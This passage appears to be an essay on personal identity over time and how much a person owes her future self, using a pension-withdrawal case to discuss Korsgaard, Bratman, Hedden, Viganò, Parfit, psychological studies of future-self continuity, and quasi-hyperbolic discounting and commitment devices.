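### Deciding as a representative

Parfit compared a person to a nation, but Korsgaard thinks a state is a better comparison. In her usage, a nation is a group with a shared history and traditions. It becomes a state when its members adopt a way of settling conflicts, making decisions and planning together. To do this, they only have to treat the decisions of certain people or bodies as authoritative, which does not create an extra entity.

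Korsgaard does not apply this to pensions, but the comparison suggests where a present self might get her authority. A parliament can pass laws that affect people for decades because it is the body that currently decides for the state. Similarly, the woman of 30 can decide about the money because the agent whose life it is has to act now, and she is the one in a position to decide for that agent. Her decision has authority even if it is unwise, as a bad law does.

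The same comparison limits her authority. A parliament that sold public land to pay for its members' holidays would be abusing its position, and the woman would be doing something similar if she took the money only because she would be the one to enjoy it. Brink's comparison between a person and a nation did not explain why a woman of 30 should have an official's duty to the rest of her life. Korsgaard can answer that the woman has standing to decide only as that official, since there is no merely present self for whom she could act instead. The limit is loose, however, because the year abroad is as much a part of her life as her old age, and a representative may give it priority as long as she takes the rest into account.

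In *The Politics of the Self*, Lenman (2009) proposes a stricter standard, modelled on contractualism, the view in ethics that people should not treat others in ways they could not justify to them. Ideally, a person's choices would be acceptable to her from her point of view at every time in her life. Unreasonable objections do not count, so someone who abandons the neo-Nazi beliefs of his youth need not worry that his younger self would have despised him. But Lenman accepts that people judge what is reasonable by the outlook they have at the time. The woman of 30 would therefore use her current values to decide which complaints from her later self deserve an answer.

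### Why earlier plans carry weight

If the present self is a representative, she also inherits decisions from her predecessors. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, the philosopher Michael Bratman (2017) explains why she should give those decisions some weight. People have limited time and knowledge, so they rely on partial plans and fill in the details later. A plan settles what to do, raises questions about how to do it, and rules out incompatible options. Once the woman has decided to spend next year in Lisbon, she needs to find a flat there and can ignore offers of jobs that start in the spring.

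Bratman's main example is Jean-Paul Sartre's young man, who has to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. He sees no common scale on which to compare the two. He decides to stay, then changes his mind and decides to fight. Each decision expresses something he values, so he governs himself on both occasions. But Bratman thinks he governs himself less well *over time* by switching from one to the other.

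One argument for this is that an intention's function is to settle what to do, so a person who keeps reopening the matter prevents his intentions from serving that function. Bratman considers this argument inconclusive. Someone could reply that an intention's function is to settle the matter only as long as the person thinks the reasons strongly favour what he intends, and the young man never thought they did.

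Bratman therefore compares a person acting over time with people acting together. When two people paint a house together, each intends that they will do it partly through the other's intention, and that their detailed plans will fit together. Similarly, a job applicant may decide in the afternoon how she will answer certain questions at her interview that evening. She intends to carry out this plan through the intention she will have at the interview, where she will fill in the details to fit her earlier decision. In a sense, she is acting together with herself. The parallel is only partial, since her intention in the evening cannot influence the one she had in the afternoon. For a related reason, Bratman rejects the idea that earlier and later selves bargain with each other. The earlier self will not be around to respond if the later one breaks the agreement.

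Plans can still be broken for good reason. A law student who intends to specialise in criminal law may learn something that gives her conclusive reason to switch to tort law, and refusing to switch would then be mere stubbornness. Her larger plan of getting a law degree continues. Likewise, the woman's resolution at 25 to leave her pension alone should count for something at 30 if she finds the choice evenly balanced, but it should not stop her if she has since found a much better use for the money.

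In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman accepts that the general usefulness of planning does not fully explain why anyone should stick to a plan in a particular case. He adds that keeping one's plans stable is part of governing oneself over time. This will persuade people who value that kind of self-government, as most do, but someone who does not could still ask what is irrational about changing her mind.

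### Time-slice rationality

Brian Hedden holds that changing one's mind is not irrational in itself. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, he defends two claims about a *time-slice*, a person as she is at a particular time. First, the attitudes she ought to have do not directly depend on those she has at other times. Second, her beliefs about her own past or future attitudes should affect her in the same way as her beliefs about other people's.

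Hedden imagines a physicist called Frank who switches between interpretations of quantum mechanics over the course of a day without learning anything new. Frank seems irrational, while physicists at a conference can rationally hold the same range of opinions. Hedden thinks this is because the physicists have different evidence, not because Frank is one person and they are many. In his view, if the physicists all had the same evidence, they too ought to agree.

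His main argument uses a version of the division case. A machine in New York scans a woman, destroys her body and builds two exact duplicates, one in Los Angeles and one in San Francisco. Suppose she thought there was a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, or 80% if the barometer fell, and the woman in Los Angeles now sees the barometer fall. The standard rule for updating beliefs, *conditionalization*, is:

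*P*₁(*H*) = *P*₀(*H* | *E*)

Here *P*₀ is a person's confidence before she learns *E*, and *P*₁ is her confidence afterwards. The rule requires the woman in Los Angeles to be 80% confident of rain if she is the same person as the woman from New York. If she is somebody new, the rule does not require her confidence to depend on the earlier woman's opinions. We would therefore have to solve the problem of personal identity before we could know what she should believe about the weather. Hedden finds this implausible because he thinks her present evidence should be enough to determine what she should believe. He concludes that requirements of rationality should not mention identity over time.

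Hedden thinks that replacing identity with Parfit's Relation R does not help. The relation comes in degrees, and it is hard to see how an updating rule could account for them. It is also unclear why being related to an earlier thinker in this way should bear on whether it will rain. Hedden adds that being rational means thinking and acting sensibly from one's own perspective, which consists of one's present mental state, so the past matters only through its effects on that state, such as memories.

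This argument is about belief, but Hedden also applies the view to action. A review of his book *Reasons without Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a student who wants a degree but changes her choice of subject so often that she never finishes. Hedden tries to find a conflict among the desires she has at one time. The reviewer doubts there is one, because on any given day she may want both a degree and to study a particular subject. The reviewer suggests that Hedden could accept this and say that she is indecisive, which is a different failing from irrationality. He could say the same about Sartre's young man. This position is consistent, but it leaves out how the student's decisions fit together, which is what most people would criticise.

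On Hedden's view, what the woman of 30 ought to do depends on what she believes and wants now, including anything she wants for herself at 65. The desires she will actually have at 65 have no special standing. This does not give her unlimited authority over the pension, because Hedden's theory is about what is rational, and it can be rational to spend money that one has no right to spend. If her later self is, for the purposes of rationality, like another person, her right to spend that person's money needs a separate defence.

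Hedden's argument also faces a difficulty he raised himself. In *Rationality and Synchronic Identity*, he points out that many requirements of rationality depend on identity *at* a time. Contradictory beliefs are irrational when one agent holds both, but not when two agents hold one each, and in some puzzle cases it is unclear how many agents there are. He responds by accepting that there are vastly more agents than we might have thought. Someone who finds this hard to accept could instead keep the ordinary view of agents, both at a time and over time, and allow that a few strange cases have no clear answer.

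Korsgaard can also reply that the unity she describes does not depend on first settling who is identical with whom. If the woman in Los Angeles wakes up with a half-finished book in mind, she can carry on with it as her own project without knowing whether she is the person who started it. *Guard against temptation* offers a position between Korsgaard's and Hedden's, on which the time-slice and the person over time are both units of agency, and the time-slice can identify with the person. An agent could then treat the later self as herself, but would not need to do so in order to act.

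### How far ahead do projects reach?

Even if acting does require identifying with one's future, it may not require looking 35 years ahead. Anomaly points out that a rewarding project can last a few weeks and a meaningful relationship several months. So having projects and relationships shows only that agents must last that long. A reductionist can go further and explain agency itself in terms of such activities. Sauchelli describes Carol Rovane's reply to Korsgaard, in which a person's existence consists only of suitably related intentional activities of a certain sort. On this view, a person might extend only as far as her activities do.

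Korsgaard could answer that projects overlap. Suppose each of the woman's projects takes ten years and she starts a new one every five. She is always in the middle of something, so she can never stop identifying with her future without abandoning a project. But nothing she is working on at 30 will still be going on at 65. Her projects at 30 give her reason to care about being 40, and at 40 she will have reason to care about being 50. This has the same structure as psychological continuity, and Parfit could again say that the direct links matter more.

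Bratman's point that plans have levels is a better answer. People often keep a general plan while the projects under it change. If the woman intends never to depend on her children for money, she already has a plan that includes being 65. Her pension may be part of it. But if her employer enrolled her and she has never thought about it, the pension does less to connect her with her later self. Korsgaard gives more importance to beliefs and desires that people have arrived at or endorsed than to those that persist unexamined.

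Sharing a body makes later selves depend on earlier ones, but not the reverse. At 65, the woman will have to live with whatever she does to her health and savings now. Lenman imagines finding that his past selves never studied, saved money, made friends or looked after their health, and thinks it would be very strange not to mind. But as Anomaly notes, a present self who helped a future one in the hope of getting something back now would be counting on backward causation. The shared body therefore doesn't extend Korsgaard's argument, which applies to the self in old age only for people whose plans reach that far. That probably includes most people, but not everyone.

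### People without long plans

Suppose the woman takes each year as it comes and has no particular wishes for her old age. If long-term plans are what connect her with her later self, she seems to owe that self less than a careful planner would, though she will need just as much food at 65. Korsgaard cannot cite the woman's likely lifespan as a reason for her to take up longer projects, because Korsgaard holds that the reasons for having such projects must not depend on how long one expects to survive, since the projects are what give people reasons to survive.

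Lenman takes this possibility to an extreme with creatures he calls Super-Anchorites. At each moment, such a creature is indifferent to the rest of its life and wants only to go on eating the plankton around it. He thinks such a life is just about imaginable. The need to get along with oneself over time would then depend on contingent facts about human beings, and someone who did not care about it would be very odd but not necessarily irrational. Even the woman without plans is far from a Super-Anchorite, since she can regret last year's choices and will probably regret this year's. *The trouble with prudence* (2009) suggests another reason she needs some unity. It describes prudence as a kind of integrity that holds the parts of a self together so that reasoning is possible. But she could reason perfectly well about her pension in an afternoon, so reasoning may require unity only over that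 short time.

A stronger reply does not make the present self's obligations depend on her plans. In *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*, Viganò (2023) argues that the present self does not know what principles her later self will have, but does know that her later self will be an agent with some principles of her own. She should therefore protect what anyone would need to pursue their principles, such as health, an adequate education and an income. For example, a young athlete may train for a professional career, but should also continue her education in case she later wants a different life. The present self need not keep every option open, because she is equally entitled to pursue her own principles.

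Viganò calls the later self's claim a *right to an open present*. She adapts it from Joel Feinberg's idea that children have a right to an open future, which their parents can violate by closing off important options. Feinberg did not extend this right to adults, because he thought an adult's present autonomy took precedence even over her probable future good. Viganò replies that a later self, like a child, cannot defend her interests against the person making the decision.

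By this standard, the woman may spend the 20,000 if she would still have an adequate income at 65, whether or not she has any plans for her old age. If the pension is all that would keep her out of poverty, she has a moral reason not to spend it, though other moral considerations could outweigh that reason. This protects the later self better than Korsgaard's argument does. But Viganò gets this result by treating the two selves as if they were distinct people with claims against each other, and Korsgaard argues that an agent cannot see her own future in that way.

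## Do people treat their future selves as other people?

Korsgaard's claim is about how an agent has to see her own future, while psychologists have studied how people actually see theirs. According to Scientific American, the Princeton psychologist Emily Pronin found in 2008 that people often avoided a helpful but unpleasant task if they had to do it immediately. They were more willing to sign up for one a few months or a year away, and were just as likely to sign themselves up for it as to suggest that someone else should help.

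These people seem to have treated their later selves much as they treated others, but they may simply have expected to be less busy in a year. Parfit's idea suggests the more specific prediction that the less connected a person feels with her later self, the less she will give up for it now.

### Felt similarity and patience

To test this, Ersner-Hershfield, Garton and colleagues (2009), in *Don't stop thinking about tomorrow*, showed people seven pairs of circles, ranging from no overlap to almost complete overlap. Each person picked the pair that best showed how similar they felt to the person they would be in ten years. Each also made 21 choices between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one 10 to 75 days later.

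Sixty-five Stanford students rated how similar they felt to their future selves, then chose between earlier and later sums of money at least a week afterward. Those who felt more similar chose the later sum more often (*r* = 0.42). Squaring *r* gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common, about 18% here. The correlation was 0.30 among another 40 people, who knew they would receive part of the money from one of their choices. Among 155 adults in the San Francisco area, felt similarity also correlated with the value of their assets (0.34, or 0.23 after adjusting for age), but not with their debts.

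Shane Frederick had earlier asked people to rate their similarity to their future selves on a numerical scale and found no significant link between these ratings and discounting. Ersner-Hershfield and colleagues suggest that the circles gave people a more concrete way to answer.

Their results fit Parfit's theory less well than they first appear to. Parfit was trying to justify caring less about one's later self, but how much the students said they cared about their later selves did not significantly predict their choices. The circles also referred to the self ten years ahead, whereas every reward arrived within 75 days. On Parfit's view, a student who expects to be very different in ten years still has no reason to be impatient about next month, when she will hardly have changed. A general habit of looking ahead might explain both the students' answers on the circles and their choices of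 reward.

The link with money also appears in a much larger sample. UCLA Anderson Review's *Wealth Building Behavioral Trait Holds Up in Large-Scale Study* describes a 2025 analysis of a survey in which nearly 6,400 Americans rated their connection with their later selves from 0 to 100. People with higher ratings felt better off financially, even after the researchers controlled for income and education. Those with ratings well above average were 3.4 percentage points more likely to have over $1,000 in savings. But the ratings did not correlate with how much people tended to plan, and they rose with income, from 66 among people earning $40,000 to $49,999 to 75 among those earning over $150,000. Having money may therefore make people feel more connected to their later selves, since they may be happier to think about being comfortable at 65 than about being poor.

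The connection people feel to their future selves also declines with distance in time, much like the value they give to delayed rewards. Lu and Loeckenhoff (2024), in *Age Differences in the Temporal Patterns of Self-Continuity and Temporal Discounting*, asked 461 American adults about both, over intervals from six months to ten years. A hyperbolic curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens, fitted both sets of answers better than a straight line or a constant rate of decline. This curve is not delay-consistent, so Ahmed's trader could exploit someone whose concern for her future selves followed how connected she felt to them.

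Brain scans offer a measure that depends less on how people describe their feelings. In *Saving for the future self* (2009), Ersner-Hershfield, Wimmer and Knutson scanned people while they judged how well various words described them now and in the future. The rostral anterior cingulate, a region near the front of the brain, responds differently when people judge themselves than when they judge others. The more its response differed between the present and future self, the more steeply people discounted delayed rewards in a task a week later. The sample was only 18 students, according to a personal-finance blog, White Coat Investor's *Saving for your future stranger*. *A test of a triadic conceptualization of future self-identification* adds that researchers still debate where in the brain thoughts about a future self resemble thoughts about a stranger.

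The scans may also have measured something other than attitudes to the self. In *Brain Activity in Valuation Regions While Thinking About the Future*, people only judged how long various intervals felt, yet activity in two other regions still predicted how much they discounted the future. Some people may be impatient because a year feels longer to them, regardless of how they see their future selves.

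### Changing how connected people feel

Correlations like these cannot show that feeling connected makes people patient, because income, age or a cautious temperament might produce both. If researchers choose at random whom to lead to feel more connected, the groups should be alike on average beforehand. A later difference in patience is then evidence that the manipulation caused it, though the manipulation may have changed more than the feeling of connection.

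Daniel Bartels and Lance Rips (2010) used two methods in *Psychological Connectedness and Intertemporal Choice*. In two of their five studies, people discounted benefits less over periods in which they expected to stay more psychologically connected to their future selves. In the other three, people read about characters whose lives changed drastically at different points, and preferred that the characters receive benefits before the change and bear costs after it. Parfit's argument would permit this pattern, although people were deciding for someone else.

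In *On Intertemporal Selfishness*, Bartels and Urminsky (2011) told some graduating students that graduation would change the core of who they were, and told others that it would not. The students who were told to expect change were less willing to wait for a larger reward. This is better evidence than a correlation, but a student who expects to become a different sort of person may also doubt that she will still want the reward, and that doubt would lead even a temporally neutral person to discount it.

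### Aged faces

*Increasing Saving Behavior Through Age-Progressed Renderings of the Future Self* (Hershfield, Goldstein and colleagues, 2011) reports four other experiments, which tried to make the later self easier to imagine. In the first two, people wore virtual-reality headsets and saw themselves in a virtual mirror. In the other two, they saw a photograph on a web page while choosing how much of their pay to save.

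| People analysed | What the researchers measured | Saw own aged face | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Amount of an imaginary $1,000 put towards retirement | $172 | $80 (own present face) |
| 21 | Average standardised score on three tests of patience | 0.30 | −0.27 (someone else's aged face) |
| 40 | Share of pay saved in a hypothetical plan | 6.76% | 5.20% (own present face) |
| 38 | The same, with expressionless faces | 6.17% | 4.41% (own present face) |

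In the third experiment, the aged face smiled more as people saved more, while the present face grew sadder, so people may have just moved the slider to make the face smile. The fourth experiment removed this problem, and there was still a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. People who saw their aged faces there also felt more similar to their later selves, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.057).

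All four effects were in the same direction, but the evidence is thin. The result for the imaginary $1,000 is significant only on a one-sided test, and the result of the 21-person experiment just missed statistical significance. Hershfield and colleagues called their findings preliminary. People made their choices while looking at the faces or soon afterwards, so the experiments could not show how long the effect lasted.

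Robalino, Fishbane and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger test with real savings in *Saving for retirement*, which studied 48,853 people with retirement accounts in Mexico. Over a month, half received ordinary reminders to save, and the other half received invitations to take a selfie, see it aged by about 20 years, and decide how much to save so that the person in the picture could live well. About 28% of those invited took a selfie.

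The two main tests, registered before the experiment, were whether more people would sign up for regular deposits and whether more would make any voluntary contribution. Neither showed a significant effect. In an unregistered analysis, 412 people in the selfie group (1.7%) made a one-time contribution, compared with 355 (1.5%) in the other group, or roughly one extra contributor for every 430 people invited. The selfie group contributed 54% more money in total, but Robalino and colleagues advise caution because so few people contributed anything. The scheme may still be worth running, since it costs very little, but the results only weakly support the idea that people neglect their old age because they cannot picture themselves old.

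*Does enhancing the vividness in connection with the future self increase savings* (2024) reports a field experiment with 415 customers of an investment firm. Messages about customers' future selves, with or without an aged picture, made them more likely to say they would save for retirement, but had a modest and short-lived effect on how much they invested.

### Expecting to stay the same

People may be poor at predicting what they will care about when they are older. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much their personality, values and tastes had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much theirs would change in the next ten. People generally predicted less change than people ten years older reported. In a smaller study, people said they would pay an average of $129 to see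 their current favourite band in ten years, but only $80 to see a concert today by the band that was their favourite ten years ago.

The gap might partly be an artefact of the method, because people may exaggerate how much they have changed when they recall their past. Quoidbach and colleagues tried to rule this out for personality by using a survey that had tested the same adults about ten years apart. The changes people recalled were about as large as those in the survey, while the changes people predicted were smaller.

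Another problem is that a person can expect to change without knowing in which direction. Suppose a woman rates the importance of security to her as 5 out of 7, and thinks it equally likely that she will rate it 3 or 7 in ten years. Her best single prediction is 5, which counts as no predicted change, although she is certain that her rating will move by 2. If a woman ten years older recalls a change of 2, there is a gap between predicted and recalled change, but the younger woman has not underestimated how much she will change. This uncertainty cannot explain the ticket prices, since anyone unsure whether she will still like a band should offer less for a distant concert. But those prices have a different weakness, because a band that was popular ten years ago may have got worse.

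People probably underestimate how much they will change, but these studies do not show by how much. The mistake could lead them to save more rather than less. If the woman of 30 wrongly expects to be much the same at 65, she may feel closer to her later self than the facts warrant and so save more, perhaps for a retirement she will no longer want.

### Talking to a generated self

Recent systems let people talk with a simulated later self. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) recruited 192 Americans aged 18 to 28 who were each undecided between two options, such as becoming a doctor or an engineer. Most talked for at least seven minutes with one or more AI-generated versions of themselves 30 years older, with an aged face and a copy of their voice. Each version described life after choosing a particular option. A control group thought the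 decision over in their usual way.

Among people who met one version for each option, 34% changed their choice, compared with 11% of the control group. Others also met a version who had taken a third option, which the system had devised from their stated goals. Of these, 20% switched to it, while 3% of the control group switched to an alternative of their own. But nobody had suggested a third option to the control group, so a written suggestion might have worked just as well.

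Meeting a single version appeared to move people towards its option (18% against 8% for one option, and 15% against 5% for the other). Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe these differences as marginally significant, but the groups were small. The first comparison is between 7 of 38 people and 3 of 37. A two-sided Fisher's exact test on those numbers gives a *p* of about 0.3, so chance could easily explain the difference.

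Feeling closer to the future does not seem to explain the changes, because felt continuity rose by similar amounts in every group, including the control group. People rated the conversations' reasoning about how a life had turned out more highly than their realistic faces. They may have changed their minds because they heard new arguments.

The participants reported their choices straight after the conversation, and nobody checked what they went on to do. Those who had changed their minds had weaker intentions to follow through.

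A generated self is also poor evidence of what the real one will be like. A language model generated its memories from what the participant said she wanted now, and the designers set it to show how each choice could turn out well. If the woman in the pension case met one self who had taken the year abroad and another who had kept the money, both would probably be content. Neither could tell her what she will value at 65, and if she underestimates how much she will change, both would reflect that mistake because they are based on her answers at 30. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call the generated selves simulations rather than prophecies, and warn that a company could steer its users by showing them only the futures that suit the company.

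A better simulation might give good evidence about the later self's interests, as talking to several pensioners might, but it would still lack her authority. Only the woman of 65 can accept or reject what the woman of 30 did on her behalf, and by then the money is gone.

### How people care and how they ought to care

The studies support a limited claim about how people care about their future selves. Those who feel closer to their future selves tend to be somewhat more patient, and changing how people think about those selves can change some of their choices. Most people do not treat their future selves simply as strangers, since few would put money into a pension for a stranger.

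Even a perfect correlation would not settle the dispute about rational concern. Sidgwick could take it as evidence that people commonly make a mistake, and Parfit could take it as evidence that they commonly do something he thinks permissible. The experiments also measure how connected people *feel* to their future selves, while Parfit's argument is about how connected they are. Seeing a photograph of herself altered to look older can change how connected a woman feels without changing her memories, intentions or values.

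People have duties to others, so regarding a later self as another person does not settle how to treat her. Bryan and Hershfield (2011) tested a retirement appeal based on responsibility towards one's later self in *You owe it to yourself*. Viganò raises the moral question of whether people have such a responsibility, which the success of an appeal does not answer.

Experiments can still bear on whether a particular person is choosing well. Parfit thought that people might neglect their futures because of "some failure of imagination, or some false belief", and an experiment can help show when they do. If the woman would leave her pension alone after looking at her older face for a minute, perhaps she had never properly considered being 65. But the picture might only have frightened her, and a minute looking at photographs of Lisbon might have persuaded her to go abroad after all. To decide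 which reaction to trust, she needs a view about what counts as a good reason.

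## Which preference counts when a person's choices reverse over time?

Suppose the woman in the pension case decided at 25 not to touch the money before she retired. At 30, having learned nothing new, she withdraws it. Anyone who judges what is good for her by what she chooses has to decide which choice counts. Economists and psychologists often explain such conflicts by describing one person as several selves who want different things. Some think the selves may be real, while others use them only to build a model.

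### Planners, doers and rival motives

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagines a man who plans how to spread a fixed stock of consumption over time, and whose needs and resources turn out exactly as he expected. He will follow the plan if his preferences are delay-consistent, meaning that he discounts at a constant rate. If they aren't, he will generally change it.

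A man who never notices that his preferences reverse keeps making plans and dropping them. One who does notice can *precommit*, which means removing his later options or arranging a penalty for taking them. Strotz chose to receive his annual salary over twelve months instead of nine, although this meant giving up interest he could have used. A man who can't precommit can choose the best plan that he will actually carry out. In doing so, Strotz says, the man assumes he has "no authority over his future self".

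Strotz also wrote that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals". He compared them to brothers who inherit control of a family estate one after another, each with his own favourites. But his equations require only one person, who gives each date a weight that depends on how far away it is.

In *Egonomics, or the art of self-management*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1978) describes smokers who carry no cigarettes and so have to beg for each one. Such a person, he says, "behaves like two people", one who wants clean lungs and another who loves tobacco. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, Schelling (1982) distinguishes this from an ordinary change of mood. After breakfast he has little interest in dinner, but he can still plan a good one, because he wants his preferences at dinner time to decide what he eats. By contrast, someone who asks for a hotel room without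 a television because he knows he will want to watch the late film is trying to frustrate his later preference.

People with ordinary changes of mood behave as if an impartial manager looked after all their moods. Schelling thought that in cases of real conflict, different selves take turns in command, with no such manager over them. He claimed only that people act *as if* they had two selves, but the more he thought about it, the less reason he saw to rule out that they really do.

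Hersh Shefrin and Richard Thaler's *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (1978) models a person as one *planner* and a separate *doer* for each period of her life. Each doer controls consumption in its own period and cares about nothing else, while the planner cares about the satisfaction of all the doers. In a lecture published by Chicago Booth, Thaler recalls that his dinner guests thanked him for taking away a bowl of cashews they had been eating. In the model's terms, their planners were glad of a rule that their doers could not break. A planner can also make a doer feel guilty, but guilt works like a tax, taking some of the pleasure out of every bite. Shefrin and Thaler use the two roles as a modelling device, borrowed from the economic theory of employers and employees.

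The psychiatrist George Ainslie came closer to treating the parties as real, though as competing motives rather than people. On his account, a motive becomes dominant when its reward is near and loses that dominance afterwards. The conflict can end in a truce if the person treats each choice as a precedent. A dieter who eats cake today has evidence that she will eat it tomorrow too, so she is in effect choosing between many days of cake and many days without. Unlike the bargains between selves that Bratman rejected, this truce does not need an earlier self to punish the dieter for breaking it, because breaking it makes her lose confidence that she will keep to the diet.

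### A formula for present bias

The model that behavioural economists use most often is *quasi-hyperbolic discounting*. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak devised it in 1968 to describe how one generation cares about the next, and Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, applied it to a single person. Her total utility at time *t* is:

*U*ₜ = *u*ₜ + *β*(*δu*ₜ₊₁ + *δ*²*u*ₜ₊₂ + *δ*³*u*ₜ₊₃ + …)

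Here *u* is her well-being in each period, *δ* discounts it at a steady rate for each period of delay, and *β* reduces everything after the present by the same proportion. If *β* is 1, she discounts at a constant rate and her plans never conflict. If *β* is below 1, she has *present bias*.

Suppose *β* = 0.6 and *δ* = 1, so a person values anything she has to wait for at 60% of its full value, however long the wait. She chooses between 100 units of well-being and 130 units one day later.

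| When she chooses | Value of the 100 | Value of the 130 | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the day the 100 is available | 100 | 0.6 × 130 = 78 | 100 |
| 30 days before that | 0.6 × 100 = 60 | 0.6 × 130 = 78 | 130 |

Thirty days ahead, she would give up as much as 18 units right away for a lock that made her wait for the 130. Without the lock, she will take the 100 when the day comes. A trader like Ahmed's could therefore exploit her.

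Ainslie's precedents could serve the same purpose as a lock. Suppose she faces the same choice on three successive days and believes that whatever she does today she will do on the other two. Taking the 100 each time is worth 100 + 60 + 60 = 220 to her now, and waiting each time is worth 3 × 78 = 234, so she waits. If she stops believing that one lapse will lead to others, she compares only 100 with 78 and takes the 100.

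In the pension case, present bias this strong would not by itself make the woman take the 20,000, because 60% of 79,000 is 47,400, which is still more. But she may also discount at a steady annual rate. The next table shows what happens at three rates, assuming that the year abroad counts as an immediate benefit and that money does her as much good at 65 as at 30. At 25, both options are in the future, so *β* reduces both equally and doesn't affect her plan.

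| Steady annual rate | 79,000 as valued at 30, with *β* = 1 | 79,000 as valued at 30, with *β* = 0.6 | Her plan at 25 | Her choice at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 39,500 | 23,700 | Leave it | Leave it |
| 3% | 28,100 | 16,800 | Leave it | Take the 20,000 |
| 5% | 14,300 | 8,600 | Take the 20,000 | Take the 20,000 |

Her plan and her choice come apart only if her steady rate is between about 2.5% and 4%.

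Laibson analyses such a person as a series of selves playing a game, in which each self controls one period and tries to anticipate the others. He describes this as standard practice, and it does not commit him to any view of what people are. *β* also does not measure psychological connectedness, because the whole drop from 1 to 0.6 comes between today and tomorrow, when a person hardly changes. Parfit's argument for discounting therefore does not support this drop.

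### The case for the long-run view

Economists often judge the welfare of a present-biased person by her own formula with *β* set to 1. By this *long-run criterion*, the 130 is better for her than the 100, and at a steady rate of 3% she should leave her pension alone. Similarly, Strotz would trust a man to decide how much to save and spend over the rest of his life, as long as the plan started a couple of years later. He worried about decisions that bring immediate satisfaction but leave the person worse off later.

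Shefrin and Thaler agree with this but point out that nothing in Strotz's model supports it. They imagine a man who prefers fish to meat at three in the afternoon and meat to fish at dinner time. If he shops at three, knowing he will change his mind, buying fish makes sense only if his afternoon preference is in some way the right one. Another man always orders too much in restaurants because he is hungry and can smell the food. He would do well to order by telephone in the afternoon, since he himself thinks that hunger distorts his judgment. In their view, the earlier preference should win when the person agrees that the later one is biased.

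This gives the long-run criterion a better basis, because the economist no longer has to decide for her which preference counts. It also suggests a test, since people who think their later choices will be mistaken should be willing to restrict them.

### Who wants to be held to a plan?

Present bias seems to be common. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2021), in *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias*, pooled 81 estimates of *β* from 62 papers. The average was 0.82 for money and 0.66 for other rewards. Researchers seem to have been more likely to report strong present bias than weak, and correcting for this raised the overall estimate to 0.87. A person with that *β* would take 100 now over 110 tomorrow, but would wait for 130.

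Choices about money are an imperfect guide, as Ericson and Laibson (2018) explain in *Intertemporal Choice*. The theory is about when people enjoy things, and someone with savings can enjoy a meal today whether a payment arrives today or next week. People may also doubt that a promised payment will come. If a woman thought she had a 40% chance of never receiving anything she had to wait for, she would value 100 today at 100 and 130 tomorrow at 78, just as in the example. She would also plan to wait for the 130 if both payments were a month away. Setting her *β* to 1 would then treat a sensible precaution as a weakness to be corrected. Ericson and Laibson therefore use the term *present focus*, since "bias" implies that the behaviour is a mistake.

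When researchers offer people a way to commit themselves, many accept, but usually not a majority. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, found that 28% of bank customers in the Philippines who were offered a savings account with restricted withdrawals opened one. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) gave smokers the chance to deposit money they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later, and 11% signed up.

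Outside experiments, contracts that only restrict the buyer are rare, and Ericson and Laibson report that people usually offer little for them. This is puzzling if *β* is well below 1, since the woman in the example would pay up to 18 units for a lock. One possible explanation is that she doesn't realise she will change her mind. Strotz's explanation was that people will also pay to keep their options open because they are unsure what they will want and what opportunities they will have.

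People may instead commit themselves through things they buy for other purposes. Laibson notes that over two-thirds of American household assets at the end of 1994, including pensions and houses, were hard to turn into cash quickly. He compares such assets to the goose that laid golden eggs, because trying to get the benefits early destroys much of the value. But people also need somewhere to live, and pensions often have tax advantages, so this figure does not measure how many people want to be bound.

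Even people who choose commitment may not do so for the reason the theory gives. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) offered contracts to more than 1,200 members of a gym. Many took contracts that penalised them for going too rarely, and these contracts increased exercise. But about half of them also took a contract that penalised them for going too often. Present bias cannot explain wanting both, and some people may have misjudged what the contracts were worth or wanted to please the researchers. By a separate measure, people who took contracts were hardly more inconsistent over time than those who did not. When Carrera and colleagues made people more aware of their inconsistency, demand for the contracts fell. According to their model, offering the contracts left people worse off overall, and a simple payment for each visit would have increased exercise as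 much, more efficiently.

Commitment can also fail people who want it. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Do You Know Your Future Self?* describes a trial of accounts in which savers agreed to pay a penalty if they missed their targets. Average savings rose, but 55% of those who opened an account defaulted and lost one to two days' wages. They seem to have overestimated their self-control or underestimated how hard saving would be.

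The test therefore gives the long-run criterion only partial support. Some people agree to restrict their own later choices, but most of those offered the chance decline it. Accepting also does not show that a person's plan is a better guide to her interests than her later choice.

### When the planner is wrong

Schelling gives a reason to distrust even a person's sincere judgment that her plan is right. In a film of *Moby Dick*, sailors hold Captain Ahab down while the blacksmith burns the stump of his leg to save his life. Ahab begs them to stop but later bears them no grudge. Schelling first thought this an easy case, since in Ahab's place he would thank the sailors afterwards. Then he imagined recovering, thanking them, and hearing that his other leg had to be burned too. He wondered whether he would hold back his thanks, in case the sailors took them as permission to do it again.

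A man who is safe from the iron can easily say that the pain is worth it. Schelling saw the same problem in more ordinary cases, including his own opinions about getting up in the morning. He was always awake when he wrote about it, so his opinions did not reflect the preference of the self who would rather stay in bed. He concluded that he could not weigh an hour of agony against the rest of a life, and that he was only taking sides when he favored the Ahab who wants to live.

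Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman make a similar point against economists in *Escaping Paternalism* (2020). If a person is patient about next month and impatient about today, her choices are inconsistent, but this doesn't show which of them is mistaken. The mistake could be the planner's excessive restraint or the doer's overindulgence. The woman who resolved at 25 never to touch her pension may have given too little weight to how much she would want to travel.

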